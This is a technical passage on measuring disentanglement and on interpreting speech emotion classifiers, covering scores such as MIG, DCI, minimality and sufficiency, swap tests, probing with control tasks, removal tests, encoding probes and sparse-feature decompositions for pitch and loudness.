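Almudévar and Ortega first tested the scores on embeddings they constructed by formula, so they knew the right answers. They generated four factors with five classes each, and separately varied how strongly the factors depended on one another and how much each coordinate mixed them. Only minimality and sufficiency behaved as intended throughout. MIG never reached its maximum when the factors were strongly dependent. DCI's modularity and compactness scores hardly changed with dependence, but they stayed below 1 even for a perfect embedding of independent factors. When the researchers added a nuisance to the coordinates, only minimality fell.

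They then trained 36 encoders on each of three image sets and checked whether the scores predicted anything useful. Sufficiency tracked how accurately a small classifier could predict a factor from a single coordinate after training on 1,000 examples. Minimality tracked the Interventional Robustness Score, which measures whether a coordinate stays the same when other factors change. Both relationships held when the researchers made the factors correlated, but the relationships for the other scores weakened or varied.

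This is good evidence that the estimates are stable but weaker evidence that they are useful, because predicting a factor from one coordinate is nearly the definition of sufficiency, and robustness to other factors is close to the definition of minimality.

Binning also works badly for blocks of coordinates, because the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Three loudness coordinates with 20 bins each give 8,000 combinations, more than the 5,531 recordings in the four-emotion version of IEMOCAP. Four bins each would give a manageable 64. Almudévar and Ortega suggest other estimators for larger blocks, including one based on how well a trained model predicts the factor.

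### When a mixed coordinate scores well

Minimality also has a weakness when factors are correlated. The next table extends the two-level example to a badly mixed coordinate, which has a different value for each combination of pitch and loudness.

| Recordings in which pitch and loudness match | MIG, perfect embedding | Minimality, perfect loudness coordinate | Minimality, mixed coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
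| 50% (independent) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

When pitch and loudness almost always match, the mixed coordinate scores 0.93. Almudévar and Ortega consider this rise correct, because most of what the coordinate contains can then be attributed to loudness. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that a score should depend only on the encoder, not on how the factors are correlated in the test data.

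The stricter view seems right for explaining predictions. A coordinate that mixes pitch and loudness would give a wrong explanation for a quiet, high-pitched voice, but the average score would still be high because such voices are rare in the test set. A score of 0.93 is therefore weak evidence of disentanglement unless the test set contains enough recordings that are high in one factor and low in another.

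Joshi and colleagues tested several older scores, though not minimality or sufficiency, on artificial encoders with known properties. One was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each factor with one coordinate and averages the correlations. The MCC approached 1 for thoroughly mixed encoders when the factors were strongly correlated. It was also 0.83 for random numbers when there were half as many coordinates as recordings. They consider it unreliable once the number of coordinates reaches a tenth of the number of recordings. With 560 test recordings, a 16-dimensional embedding is well below that limit, but a 192-dimensional one is above it.

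DCI's modularity score had a different problem. For encoders that mixed the factors linearly, it rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per factor to about 0.80 with ten. The emotion classifier of Almudévar and colleagues has 16 coordinates for three factors, more than five per factor, so a high score could partly reflect the number of coordinates. But the study did not cover factors with discrete levels, so its exact figures may not carry over.

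Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting a random encoder's scores alongside those of the encoder being tested. *Who Guards the Guardians?* also supports comparing only embeddings of the same size, or using several scores when sizes differ. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) describes another safeguard, training on correlated data but computing the scores on uncorrelated test sets. In its experiments, methods that forced parts of the embedding to be independent reduced the overlap between those parts but lost information about the factors, while the other methods kept the information but also more of the overlap. A single score would have made either group look better than it was.

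### Scores for speech embeddings

Kuhlmann and colleagues show how hard DCI is to interpret on natural speech. They trained autoencoders to compress and reconstruct embeddings from a speaker-recognition network, varying how strongly training encouraged the compressed coordinates to be independent. Nobody knows the true factors behind a voice, so they scored the coordinates against ten acoustic measurements, such as average pitch and formant frequencies.

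| Embedding | Compactness | Modularity | Equal error rate for speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.9% |
| Autoencoder, no pressure | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1.0% |
| Autoencoder, moderate pressure | 0.45 | 0.21 | 3.6% |
| Autoencoder, strong pressure | 0.27 | 0.25 | 31.5% |

Moderate pressure concentrated each factor in fewer coordinates but made more factors share the same coordinates. Strong pressure destroyed most of the information about who was speaking. Kuhlmann and colleagues consider the low modularity reasonable because the ten measurements are highly correlated. They may be right, but the coordinates may also mix factors more than the correlations require. DCI cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a conditional test or a balanced test set could.

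Synthetic speech gives researchers more control over the factors. In *Learning Disentangled Speech Representations* (2023), Brima, Krumnack and colleagues built SynSpeech, a set of 184,560 synthetic utterances with known speaker, gender, text and speaking style. They used it to test RAVE, an audio model they had trained without factor labels, and reduced the model's output to 16 dimensions.

| Factor | Highest MIG of any dimension | Explicitness, best single dimension | Explicitness, all 16 |
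|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | 0.027 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Gender | 0.003 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Speaking style | 0.008 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Average signal strength | 0.004 | 0.58 | 0.81 |

An explicitness of 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect classification. The model kept a lot of information about signal strength, the closest of these factors to loudness, but spread it over many dimensions. The scores are also inconsistent about where information is. Dimension 4 was the best single predictor of gender, but its MIG was only 0.0002. Brima and colleagues note that binning continuous values may introduce errors into scores such as MIG.

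SynSpeech is less useful for testing pitch and loudness separately, because its styles change both at once. A whisper, for example, is quiet and has no vocal-fold pitch. A benchmark for named acoustic factors would have to vary pitch and loudness independently.

### The swap test

In *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations*, Ziogas, Al Shehhi and colleagues (2026) do more than measure associations. Their network splits a signal into frequency bands and encodes each band in its own block of coordinates. They tested the blocks in three ways on simulated vowels, in which the lowest two formants depended mainly on the vowel and the third mainly on the speaker.

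1. They predicted the vowel and the speaker from each block alone. The two lower bands were better for vowels, and the highest band was better for speakers.
2. They removed one block and predicted the factors from the rest. Without the highest band, accuracy fell by 0.12 for speakers but only 0.02 for vowels.
3. They took two short frames that differed in a single factor and moved one block from one frame to the other. If the block holds the speaker, for example, the predicted speaker should change to that of the other frame. They subtracted the effect of a matched control swap. Swapping the highest band mainly changed the predicted speaker, while swapping the lower two mainly changed the vowel.

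The swap shows more than the first two tests because it checks whether moving one block is enough to change a predictor's output. Ziogas and colleagues also divided the same coordinates into random blocks 20 times. The real blocks were usually more specific to one factor than the random ones, so having several blocks does not by itself explain the result.

On recordings of natural speech, the highest band again held the most speaker information. It scored 0.34 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, and no other block scored above 0.14. But a linear model could hardly predict the phonemes from any block or from the full embedding, which scored 0.07. The study therefore supports the claim that one block is speaker-specific in natural speech, but not that the embedding cleanly separates speaker from phoneme.

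It also shows why correlation between factors matters in a test set. Classifiers trained on the embedding identified one factor with 91% accuracy on synthetic signals where two factors were correlated, but accuracy fell to 64% on a test set where the factors were independent. The classifiers presumably owed much of their original accuracy to using the other factor as a clue.

A better disentanglement score did not make the embedding better at recognising emotion. On IEMOCAP, one version of the network had higher DCI modularity than simpler methods (0.237, compared with 0.182 for the unprocessed spectral input). But the network's versions recognised emotion with 43% to 46% accuracy, while the other methods reached 46% to 58%.

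### Preparing the test recordings

The test speakers must be absent from the training data. Otherwise, the encoder could learn to recognise each speaker and output that person's usual pitch. Ziogas and colleagues found an extreme case in recordings of patients with a motor neurone disease, each of whom was at a single disease stage. Classifiers predicted the stage with up to 94% accuracy when the same patients appeared in training and testing. With new patients, accuracy was at most 34%, the same as always guessing the most common stage.

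A single test speaker may have few recordings at some pitch levels, which makes her scores unstable. Engineers can instead pool the named coordinates of all the test speakers, even though different networks computed them, because fixed prototypes give these coordinates the same targets in every fold. They can't pool the free coordinates, because the meaning of those may change from fold to fold.

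The next step is to draw a balanced subset. Suppose 2,800 pooled recordings are each labelled high or low for pitch and for loudness, and the two levels match in 80% of them. Each of the two mismatched combinations then has 280 recordings. Taking 280 from every combination leaves 1,120 recordings with no correlation between the two levels. The difference between the scores on the full and balanced sets shows how far the embedding relies on the usual correlation, so both scores are worth reporting.

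The report should give minimality and sufficiency for each factor, with their shuffled baselines, and the share of recordings for which the largest coordinate in the factor's block matches the measured level. An average over factors could hide a complete failure on pitch variation if the results for loudness were good.

### Predicting each factor from the other coordinates

Loudness itself predicts pitch, so it proves little if the loudness coordinates predict pitch better than chance. The comparison should be with a model that predicts pitch from the measured loudness. Here are invented results for predicting three equally common pitch levels.

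| What the model receives | Correct pitch levels |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% |
| Measured loudness | 48% |
| Measured loudness and clean loudness coordinates | 48% |
| Measured loudness and contaminated loudness coordinates | 61% |

The rise from 48% to 61% shows that the coordinates contain information about pitch that loudness does not explain. The models should receive loudness in LKFS, not just its level, because otherwise harmless detail about loudness could produce a similar rise. They should also be able to fit curved relationships, and be tested on speakers they were not trained on.

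The same method can find a second copy of a factor. For loudness, it compares a prediction from the loudness coordinates alone with one that also uses the free coordinates. If adding the free coordinates improves the prediction, they contain information about loudness that the loudness coordinates lack. An exact copy wouldn't improve the prediction, but predicting loudness from the free coordinates alone will reveal it.

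### Altering the recording

Besides using predictions to find associations, researchers can use software to change one factor in a recording and see which coordinates change. Ziogas and colleagues did something similar, varying one factor at a time in the input and plotting how each coordinate changed.

Gain is the easiest factor to change. Raising it by 6 dB moves a recording from −23 to −17 LKFS, or from medium to high loudness if the cuts between levels are at −26 and −20. The loudness block should change from about (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1), a distance of 1.41, and the other coordinates should not change. The louder copy must not clip, since clipping adds distortion.

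To change the pitch alone, a speech-analysis program can separate the vocal-fold vibration from the resonances of the vocal tract (the formants), then resynthesise the recording with a higher pitch. Playing the recording faster would also raise the formants and shorten the recording. Resynthesis leaves its own traces, so researchers should also run a control copy through the same program without changing its pitch. They should then remeasure the pitch and loudness of every copy to confirm what changed.

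Here are invented average distances that each block moved, compared with the original recording.

| Alteration | Median pitch | Pitch variation | Loudness | Free coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resynthesis only | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Gain raised by 6 dB | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.35 |
| Pitch raised by 3 semitones | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The gain change moved the loudness block, as it should, but also the free coordinates, which probably hold a partial copy of loudness. The pitch change moved the loudness block by 0.40, far more than resynthesis alone did. If the measured loudness stayed the same, the loudness coordinates respond to pitch.

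Raising every pitch value by 3 semitones should change the pitch-variation block if pitch variation is measured in hertz, but not if it is measured in semitones. The shift multiplies each value in hertz by 1.19, which raises the standard deviation in hertz by the same ratio but leaves the standard deviation in semitones unchanged.

Changing a recording's gain also produces the matched pair needed for a swap test. Such pairs are hard to find in natural speech. The test replaces the loudness block in the original recording's embedding with the one from the louder copy. If the logits then match those of the louder copy, the loudness block accounts for the entire effect of gain on the prediction. Otherwise, the rest of the effect passes through other coordinates.

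Gain changes are a narrow test, however, because they do not reproduce the tense voice and altered spectrum of shouting. If the loudness block predicts measured loudness well but responds only weakly to gain, it has probably learned vocal effort instead.

### Common signs of failure

| Sign | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| The loudness block does not respond to gain | Preprocessing removes the level, or the encoder relies on vocal effort |
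| A block matches its factor only for training speakers | The encoder recognises speakers, or there are too few of them |
| Low minimality, high sufficiency | Leakage, finer detail about the same factor, or too many bins |
| High minimality, low sufficiency | The block recognises some levels but not others |
| Scores fall on the balanced subset | The encoder uses one factor as a clue to another |
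| The loudness block helps to predict pitch when measured loudness is known | The block mixes the two factors, or λ is too low to keep pitch out |
| The free coordinates respond to gain | They hold a second copy of loudness |
| Shuffled factors score nearly as well as real ones | Too many bins or coordinates for the number of recordings |

Some of these have simple remedies, such as using fewer bins or scaling the input differently. If the encoder infers one factor from another, raising λ may not help, because the wrong cue can produce nearly the right code for most of the training set. Adding copies of the training recordings with altered gain or pitch can break the correlation, provided that their factors are measured again and each copy gets a new prototype. The emotion label is harder to handle, because a large enough change in pitch or loudness may also change which emotion listeners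 hear.

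## Probing and decomposing a model after training

Most speech classifiers in use today were trained only to predict labels, so engineers have no intended factor to test each embedding coordinate against. They can still look for pitch and loudness in these models without retraining them. A probe tests whether a property can be predicted from the embeddings. Decomposition rewrites the embeddings as a new set of numbers that may be easier to match to named factors.

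### A probe for pitch, step by step

1. Freeze the model, so that nothing in the later steps can change its parameters.
2. Run each recording through the model and save the embedding. Many speech models produce one vector for every 20 milliseconds in each layer, so average these over time to get one vector per recording.
3. Measure the median pitch of each recording in semitones.
4. Divide the recordings into a training set and a test set that have no speakers in common, so that the probe cannot rely on recognising people.
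5. Train a small predictor on the training embeddings. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant.
6. Predict the pitch of the test recordings and compare the predictions with the measurements. The usual score is R², which is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared differences from the average pitch. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.
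7. Compare the score with baselines.

The last step matters because a high score can have uninteresting causes.

| Baseline | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Predicting pitch from the speaker's sex | Whether the probe does more than tell men from women |
| Probing the same network with random parameters | Whether training had anything to do with the result |
| Probing the averaged spectrogram | Whether pitch is easier to predict from the embedding than from the input |
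| Predicting pitch from measured loudness | Whether the probe could be relying on a correlated factor |

The first baseline can be strong. Suppose that half the speakers are men with an average pitch of 120 Hz, half are women with an average of 210 Hz, and the standard deviation within each sex is 20 Hz. Predicting pitch from sex alone gives an R² of 0.84. A probe that scores 0.95 explains 70% of the variation that sex leaves unexplained, although its R² is only 0.11 higher.

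### Control tasks and the size of the probe

A probe with many parameters may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the embedding contains. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, credit Hewitt and Liang (2019) with arguing that probes therefore need a control task. Hewitt and Liang, working with text, gave each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could score well only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

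For median pitch, a control task can assign each speaker a pitch level at random. Here are invented results for three levels, with both tasks tested on new recordings of the training speakers.

| Probe | Measured pitch level | Random level for each speaker | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 80% | 45% | 35 points |
| One hidden layer of 500 units | 84% | 78% | 6 points |

The larger probe predicts pitch slightly better, but it could have reached most of its score by memorising speakers. The linear probe's result is therefore better evidence that the embedding represents pitch.

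The control score also depends on the embedding. If the embedding makes speakers very easy to recognise, even a linear probe may do well on random levels. Selectivity is then low for any probe, and the test on unseen speakers is more useful. A probe cannot predict random levels for speakers it has not seen, so it cannot score well on this test by memorising.

A linear probe that predicts three levels from a 768-dimensional vector has 2,307 parameters. Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, used a hidden layer of 500 units, which raises the number to about 386,000. They acknowledge that a small probe may miss information that the model stores in a complicated form, while a large one makes it hard to tell whether its accuracy comes from the embedding or from the probe's own learning.

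A linear probe is the natural choice for an embedding that feeds a linear output layer, because that layer can also only use weighted sums of the coordinates. For a layer deeper inside the network, a small non-linear probe is also reasonable, since the layers after it are non-linear.

### Which layers contain pitch

Chiu and colleagues probed every layer of 11 models trained on unlabelled speech, including versions of Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT. They also probed five speaker-recognition networks, each of which produces a single embedding. The probes predicted whether the pitch, energy and tempo of a recording were low, normal or high. The table gives validation accuracy, using the best layer of each of the 11 models. These models have 12, 24 or 48 layers, and layer 0 is the stage before the first layer.

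| Property | Best layer | 11 speech models | 5 speaker-recognition networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0 to 3 | 92.2–94.1% | 83.7–86.3% |
| Energy | 0 to 19 | 67.1–73.4% | 64.6–67.4% |
| Tempo | 8 to 48 | 84.8–87.7% | 67.5–68.7% |

Pitch was easiest to predict from the earliest layers of every model. Energy was much harder to predict, possibly because preprocessing scales every recording to the same level.

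The validation set has 23,603 recordings, so its scores are precise. The separate test set has only 200, so a pitch score of 93% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, which is too wide to rank the models.

A larger problem is that Chiu and colleagues split the data by recording rather than by speaker. Their probes could also identify which of 1,327 speakers was talking, with up to 98.7% validation accuracy, so some of the success on pitch may come from recognising speakers. Their emotion scores of 92% to 96% should be compared with always answering "neutral", which would be right roughly 84% of the time or more, because emotional corpora make up only 16% of the data and everything else counts as neutral.

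In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the pitch, in hertz, of single 20-millisecond frames, and tested them on six speakers held out from a set of 20. The speakers' pitch had been measured with a laryngograph, a sensor on the throat. The first layer gave the best predictions, with an R² of 0.89 for HuBERT and 0.92 for Wav2Vec2. In the middle layers of Wav2Vec2, R² fell to between 0.68 and 0.77.

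Probes that classified a frame's pitch as above or below the speaker's own median, by contrast, did best in the middle of the network, at layer 7 of HuBERT and layer 5 of Wav2Vec2. The differences between layers were small, with F1 scores of about 0.80 to 0.86 across all layers. A probe for "high-pitched" and one for "high-pitched for this speaker" may therefore work best on different layers.

Tanibata and colleagues trained HuBERT and Wav2Vec2 from scratch and probed them throughout training. After only 100 of 650,000 training steps, the best layer already had an F1 of about 0.74 on relative pitch, compared with about 0.85 at the end. If guessing gives 0.5, the nearly untrained network had made about two-thirds of the final improvement over guessing. Recognition of phonemes (individual speech sounds) started at 0.18 and reached 0.76 for HuBERT and 0.83 for Wav2Vec2. So the models had to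 learn phonemes, while much of the pitch information seems to pass through the network regardless of training. They leave open how much of the early pitch score is due to the network's architecture and how much to the input. They trained each model only once and tested only English read speech.

In *INSIDESSL*, Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026) also found that linear probes predict pitch best from early layers. When they shifted the pitch of the recordings, the deeper layers of WavLM, a model related to HuBERT, changed much less than the early ones. This agrees with the probe results, and it is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the pitch themselves.

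### Pitch in speaker embeddings

A probe can predict pitch well from an embedding that has no single coordinate for pitch. Rautenberg, Kuhlmann and colleagues (2023), in *On Feature Importance and Interpretability of Speaker Representations*, probed a 64-dimensional embedding from a network that separates the stable parts of a voice from the fast-changing ones. They trained probes on 70% of 300 German speakers and tested the probes on the rest. A linear probe predicted average pitch with an R² of 0.95, and the best combination of probes reached 0.97.

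The speakers included men and women, and separate classifiers could tell the sexes apart almost perfectly from the same embedding. Part of the 0.95 score therefore reflects sex. Rautenberg and colleagues do not report scores within each sex, which would show how much information about pitch the embedding contains beyond the speaker's sex.

They then used Shapley values to find which coordinates the pitch predictor relied on. The contributions were spread over most of the embedding, so no single coordinate could have served as the pitch row in a relevance matrix.

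Less familiar properties were harder to predict. For hoarseness and nasality, which an expert had labelled by ear, F1 was only 55% to 63%, barely better than guessing. A low probe score doesn't show whether the embedding lacks this information or 300 labelled speakers are too few to find it.

### Decodable but not used

The main objection to probing is that a model can encode a property without using it. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for pitch and one for loudness, each 1 for high and −1 for low. If the output weights for "angry" against "sad" are 0 for pitch and 2 for loudness, a probe can recover pitch from the embedding even though pitch has no effect on the choice between the two labels.

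| Recording | Pitch coordinate | Loudness coordinate | Log-odds of "angry" against "sad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and loud | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Low and loud | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| High and quiet | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Low and quiet | −1 | −1 | −2 |

A linear probe predicts pitch from this embedding with 100% accuracy for any speaker. A control task would not reveal a problem, because the embedding does contain pitch information. But the classifier's output is the same whether the pitch is high or low, so "angry because the voice was high" would be a wrong explanation for every recording.

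Real models could easily end up like this. Pitch is present in the input audio, and ordinary training does not penalise a model for keeping it unless it hurts performance. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Wav2Vec2 to identify speakers and found that a probe could still recognise phonemes from its top layers, although the task did not require them.

One can inspect the weights of a linear output layer to see how it uses its inputs, but this does not work for a layer in the middle of a network, because many non-linear steps separate that layer from the label.

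### Removing the property

A more direct test is to remove pitch from the embedding and see whether the predictions change. The simplest method trains a linear probe for pitch, subtracts each embedding's component along the probe's direction, and runs the rest of the network on the result. If many predictions change, the model seems to depend on pitch. Removing a random component of similar size provides a baseline, because any damage to an embedding can change some predictions.

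In the two-coordinate model, this removes the pitch coordinate and correctly leaves every prediction unchanged. But if pitch and loudness are correlated, another probe can still predict pitch from the loudness coordinate. Suppose the two match in 80% of recordings, so their correlation is 0.6. To leave nothing that correlates with pitch, the removal method must also subtract 0.6 times the pitch from the loudness coordinate.

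| Removed from the embedding | Log-odds, high and loud | Log-odds, low and loud |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| The pitch coordinate | 2 | 2 |
| Everything that correlates with pitch | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| The part of pitch that loudness does not predict | 2 | 2 |

The third row would suggest that the classifier uses pitch, even though its weight on pitch is zero. The prediction changed because removing pitch also damaged the loudness coordinate. Removing only the part of pitch that loudness does not predict avoids this error, as does testing on recordings in which pitch and loudness are uncorrelated.

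Removing pitch from the embeddings may leave the predictions unchanged even if the model uses pitch, because later layers may be able to recover it. After the removal in the third row, the four kinds of recording still have four different values on the loudness coordinate, so a non-linear network could recover pitch exactly. It is therefore worth training a non-linear probe on the altered embeddings to check how much pitch is left.

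Removal is often incomplete. In *An empirical analysis of information encoded in disentangled neural speaker representations*, Peri, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a network to remove everything unrelated to identity from speaker embeddings. Accuracy at identifying the recording microphone fell from 91.0% to 57.4%. Some of that fall came from using fewer coordinates, since an ordinary reduction to the same size lowered accuracy to 83.3%. Accuracy at classifying four emotions fell only from 91.5% to 80.9%, so most of the information about emotion survived.

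Removal tests also work on single coordinates, but people may not be able to understand a coordinate that is important to the model. *LISE* (Wu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) removed 512 yes-or-no coordinates from a speaker-recognition system, one at a time, and kept the 35 whose removal increased the error rate most. When listeners tried to tell voices with a high value on one of these coordinates from voices with a low value, they were right 49.0% of the time, no better than guessing.

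### Predicting the embedding from the properties

Shen and colleagues' encoding probe works in the reverse direction, predicting the model's internal vectors from measured properties. They fit it once with all the properties and again with one group left out, then compare how much of the vectors' variance each fit leaves unexplained.

Suppose all the properties together leave 40% of the variance unexplained, and this rises to 52% without loudness and 43% without pitch. Loudness then explains 12 percentage points of variance that the other properties cannot, and pitch explains 3. These two numbers are on the same scale, unlike the accuracies of two ordinary probes. They also allow for correlation between pitch and loudness, because the variance they share is still explained when only one of them is removed.

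Ordinary probes and encoding probes can give quite different impressions of a model. Ordinary probes on Wav2Vec2 identified speakers with 94.5% accuracy and phonemes with 70.3%, each at its best layer. But leaving phonetic or acoustic properties out of the encoding probe increased the unexplained variance more than leaving out the speaker's identity. In the top layers of the version fine-tuned to identify speakers, the encoding probe explained almost nothing without the speaker's identity, while leaving out the acoustic or phonetic properties made hardly any difference.

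These results give no separate figure for pitch, which was one of 25 measurements in the acoustic group. The size of a group also affects its score. When Shen and colleagues reduced their description of word meaning from 100 numbers to 25, its contribution fell to about 57% of the original. They advise caution when ranking groups of different sizes and consider it more reliable to compare the same group across models.

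How much of an embedding can be explained also depends on which properties are tested. In Huckvale's study, even a non-linear model using voice measurements predicted the worst-explained embedding dimension with a correlation of only 0.28. Adding the speaker's accent raised the correlation to 0.62.

An encoding probe only partly answers the objection that a model may not use the information its embeddings contain. In the two-coordinate model, the pitch coordinate accounts for half of the embedding's variance but does not affect the label. Shen and colleagues say that their method is observational and cannot establish what role a property plays in the model's computations.

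If a classifier has a linear output layer, engineers can also use the encoding probe to estimate how each logit changes with loudness. The probe estimates how much each embedding coordinate changes when loudness rises by one unit and the other properties stay the same. For each logit, multiplying these changes by its output weights and adding the products gives the expected change.

The mixed network from the start has two coordinates, pitch plus loudness and pitch minus loudness. Its weights for "angry" are 1.25 and −0.75, respectively.

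| | Change in pitch + loudness | Change in pitch − loudness | Change in the "angry" logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudness rises by 1 | 1 | −1 | 1.25 + 0.75 = 2 |
| Pitch rises by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5 |

The results, 2 and 0.5, are exactly the weights of the plain network, so we can recover a readable explanation from a mixed embedding without retraining. An ordinary linear regression of the logit on measured pitch and loudness would give the same two numbers.

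This works only if the embedding changes roughly linearly with the properties and the list includes every important one. If loud speakers also sound tense, and nobody has measured tension, the estimated effect of loudness will include the effect of tension. The results also describe the average recording, and individual recordings may differ from it.

### Rewriting the embedding as sparse features

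Decomposition starts from the embedding itself and looks for a better set of coordinates. One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that expands an embedding into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then reconstructs the embedding from them. Its loss is:

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature values

Features cannot be negative, and the second term pushes most of them to zero for any given input. Ideally, each feature then specialises in one recognisable property. The features are not named in advance, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one represents.

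Paek and colleagues analysed three networks that compress audio, using about 31 hours of music, including four-part Bach chorales, pop singing, drums and piano. They expanded the compressed vectors into 2,048 to 16,384 features, then trained linear probes to predict pitch, loudness and brightness from those features.

| Property | Classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 66 | 75–87% |
| Loudness, EnCodec | 20 | 56–63% |
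| Loudness, the other two networks | 20 | 17–49% |
| Brightness | 20 | 17–46% |

The probe weights show which features go with which note or loudness level. Paek and colleagues also edited sounds by adding the weights for a chosen note to the features and turning the result back into audio, which moved the pitch towards that note. In the example they show, the other properties stayed mostly the same. Such an edit is better evidence than a probe score because it changes the network's output.

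The paper takes the success of its linear probes as a sign that the features line up with acoustic properties, but it does not report how well the same probes do on the original vectors. If those scores are similar, pitch was already easy to predict and the autoencoder contributed little. The paper also does not test a speech classifier, so its edits show control over generated music but do not show why a classifier assigns a label.

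The idea would be straightforward to apply to a classifier with a linear output layer. The autoencoder reconstructs an embedding as a sum of directions, one per feature. Multiplying a feature's value by its direction and then by the output weights gives its contribution to each logit. The result is like a relevance matrix with one row per feature, plus a row for the reconstruction error, the part of the embedding that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. If the logit for "angry" is 3.4 and the reconstruction error contributes 0.8, nearly a quarter of the logit is not attributed to any feature.

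### Components that listeners can tell apart

Wu and colleagues argue that thousands of sparse features suit language better than voices, because people use only a few dozen words to describe how a voice sounds. Their method, LISE, instead reduces a speaker embedding of 192 or 512 numbers to 35 components. The component weights cannot be negative, so one component cannot cancel another. A penalty keeps the components nearly at right angles, which discourages overlap. The method needs no labels and leaves the original network unchanged.

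The reduction lowers accuracy. The equal error rate rose from 1.80% to 2.10% for an ECAPA-TDNN speaker-recognition network, and from 2.30% to 3.08% for an older type of network. These are relative increases of about 17% and 34%, although Wu and colleagues call the loss negligible.

The listening test is the most original part of the work. For each component, 25 listeners heard the three speakers with the highest weights and the three with the lowest, then assigned new speakers to one group or the other. They were right 83.9% of the time, compared with 59.1% when the components came from principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation.

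That is good evidence that the components correspond to something audible, at least at the extremes. The new speakers were always the next three at either end of a ranking of 5,994, so the test provides little evidence about the ordinary voices in between. An audible component can also combine several properties. Listeners described one as "slower-paced female" and another as "young female, rapid tempo", both of which combine sex with speaking rate. Three of the 35 components reflected the language being spoken.

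LISE would also need changes before it could explain an emotion classifier. Wu and colleagues averaged each speaker's recordings before fitting the components, which largely removed the differences between a person's angry and calm speech. Fitting the components to single recordings would keep these differences. Someone would then have to compare each component with measured loudness before calling it "loud".

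### Separating the words from the voice

A speech model may call a recording angry because of the words instead of the voice. *Post-hoc Disentanglement of Textual and Acoustic Features in Pre-trained Speech Encoders* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2024) separates the two in a finished model by training two small encoders on its frozen vectors.

The first encoder produces a text vector, from which a decoder must transcribe the recording. The second produces a voice vector. A classifier receives both vectors and must predict the emotion, while the text encoder stays fixed. Both stages use this loss:

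loss = task loss + β × information loss

The information loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the minimal concept bottleneck. It penalises each vector for carrying details about the input that the task does not need. The penalty therefore tends to remove pitch from the text vector and the words, which the classifier already has, from the voice vector. Without it, the two vectors overlapped.

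Mohebbi and colleagues applied the method to eight versions of HuBERT, Wav2Vec2 and Whisper, and trained a second set of voice vectors to identify speakers. They then probed everything, dividing pitch and intensity each into four equally common levels. The ranges cover the eight models.

| Vector | Word error rate | Intensity level | Pitch level | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14–61% | 43–63% | 67–80% | 90–100% |
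| Text | 15–48% | 24–28% | 27–29% | 5–7% |
| Voice, for emotion | 100% | 30–39% | 36–51% | 17–52% |
| Voice, for speaker | 99–100% | 53–56% | 78–80% | 98–100% |
| Guessing | 100% | 25% | 25% | 4% |

The text and voice vectors separate words from voice cleanly. Probes could hardly predict pitch or intensity from the text vectors, and could not transcribe speech from the voice vectors.

The pitch scores are harder to interpret because the same 24 people appear in the training and test sets. Pitch was easy to predict from exactly the vectors that also identified the speaker, so the probes may have scored well partly by identifying the speaker and predicting that person's usual pitch.

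Emotion accuracy on IEMOCAP was higher with the compressed vectors than with the original ones for six of the eight models, and rose from 63% to 72% for Whisper. Yet the voice vectors for emotion contained much less information about pitch and intensity than the originals. Much of what a probe finds in the original vectors is evidently unnecessary for recognising these four emotions.

The method has two limits when used to explain a prediction. It can show that the voice mattered but not which property of the voice, because pitch and loudness are still mixed in the voice vector. The classifier that uses the two vectors is also a new one, so it may rely on different information than a classifier trained on the original vectors, even if both give the same label.

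### Did the model call this speech angry because it was loud?

Probing describes an existing model, whereas training-time coding produces a different one. Suppose a call centre has used an emotion classifier for a year, and a caller wants to know why it labelled her angry. Engineers could train a new classifier with named coordinates, but even if it were just as accurate, its relevance matrix would explain the new classifier's label for her call, not the label she is asking about. To explain the original label, they would have to examine the old model. Engineers who are still choosing which classifier to deploy can build in the coordinates from the start.

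The next table compares the approaches on this question. Removal tests have their own row because they provide information that probes alone cannot.

| Approach | What it needs | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-time coding | Control over training, and measured loudness for every training recording | How much the loudness coordinates added to "angry" for this recording | Whether those coordinates hold only loudness, and why any earlier model gave its label |
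| Probing | The model's embeddings, and recordings with measured loudness | Whether loudness can be predicted from the embeddings | Whether the model used loudness, for this recording or any other |
| Probing with a removal test | The same, plus a way to run the rest of the model on altered embeddings | Whether the label changes when information about loudness is missing | Whether the change came from loudness or from something correlated with it, such as a tense voice |
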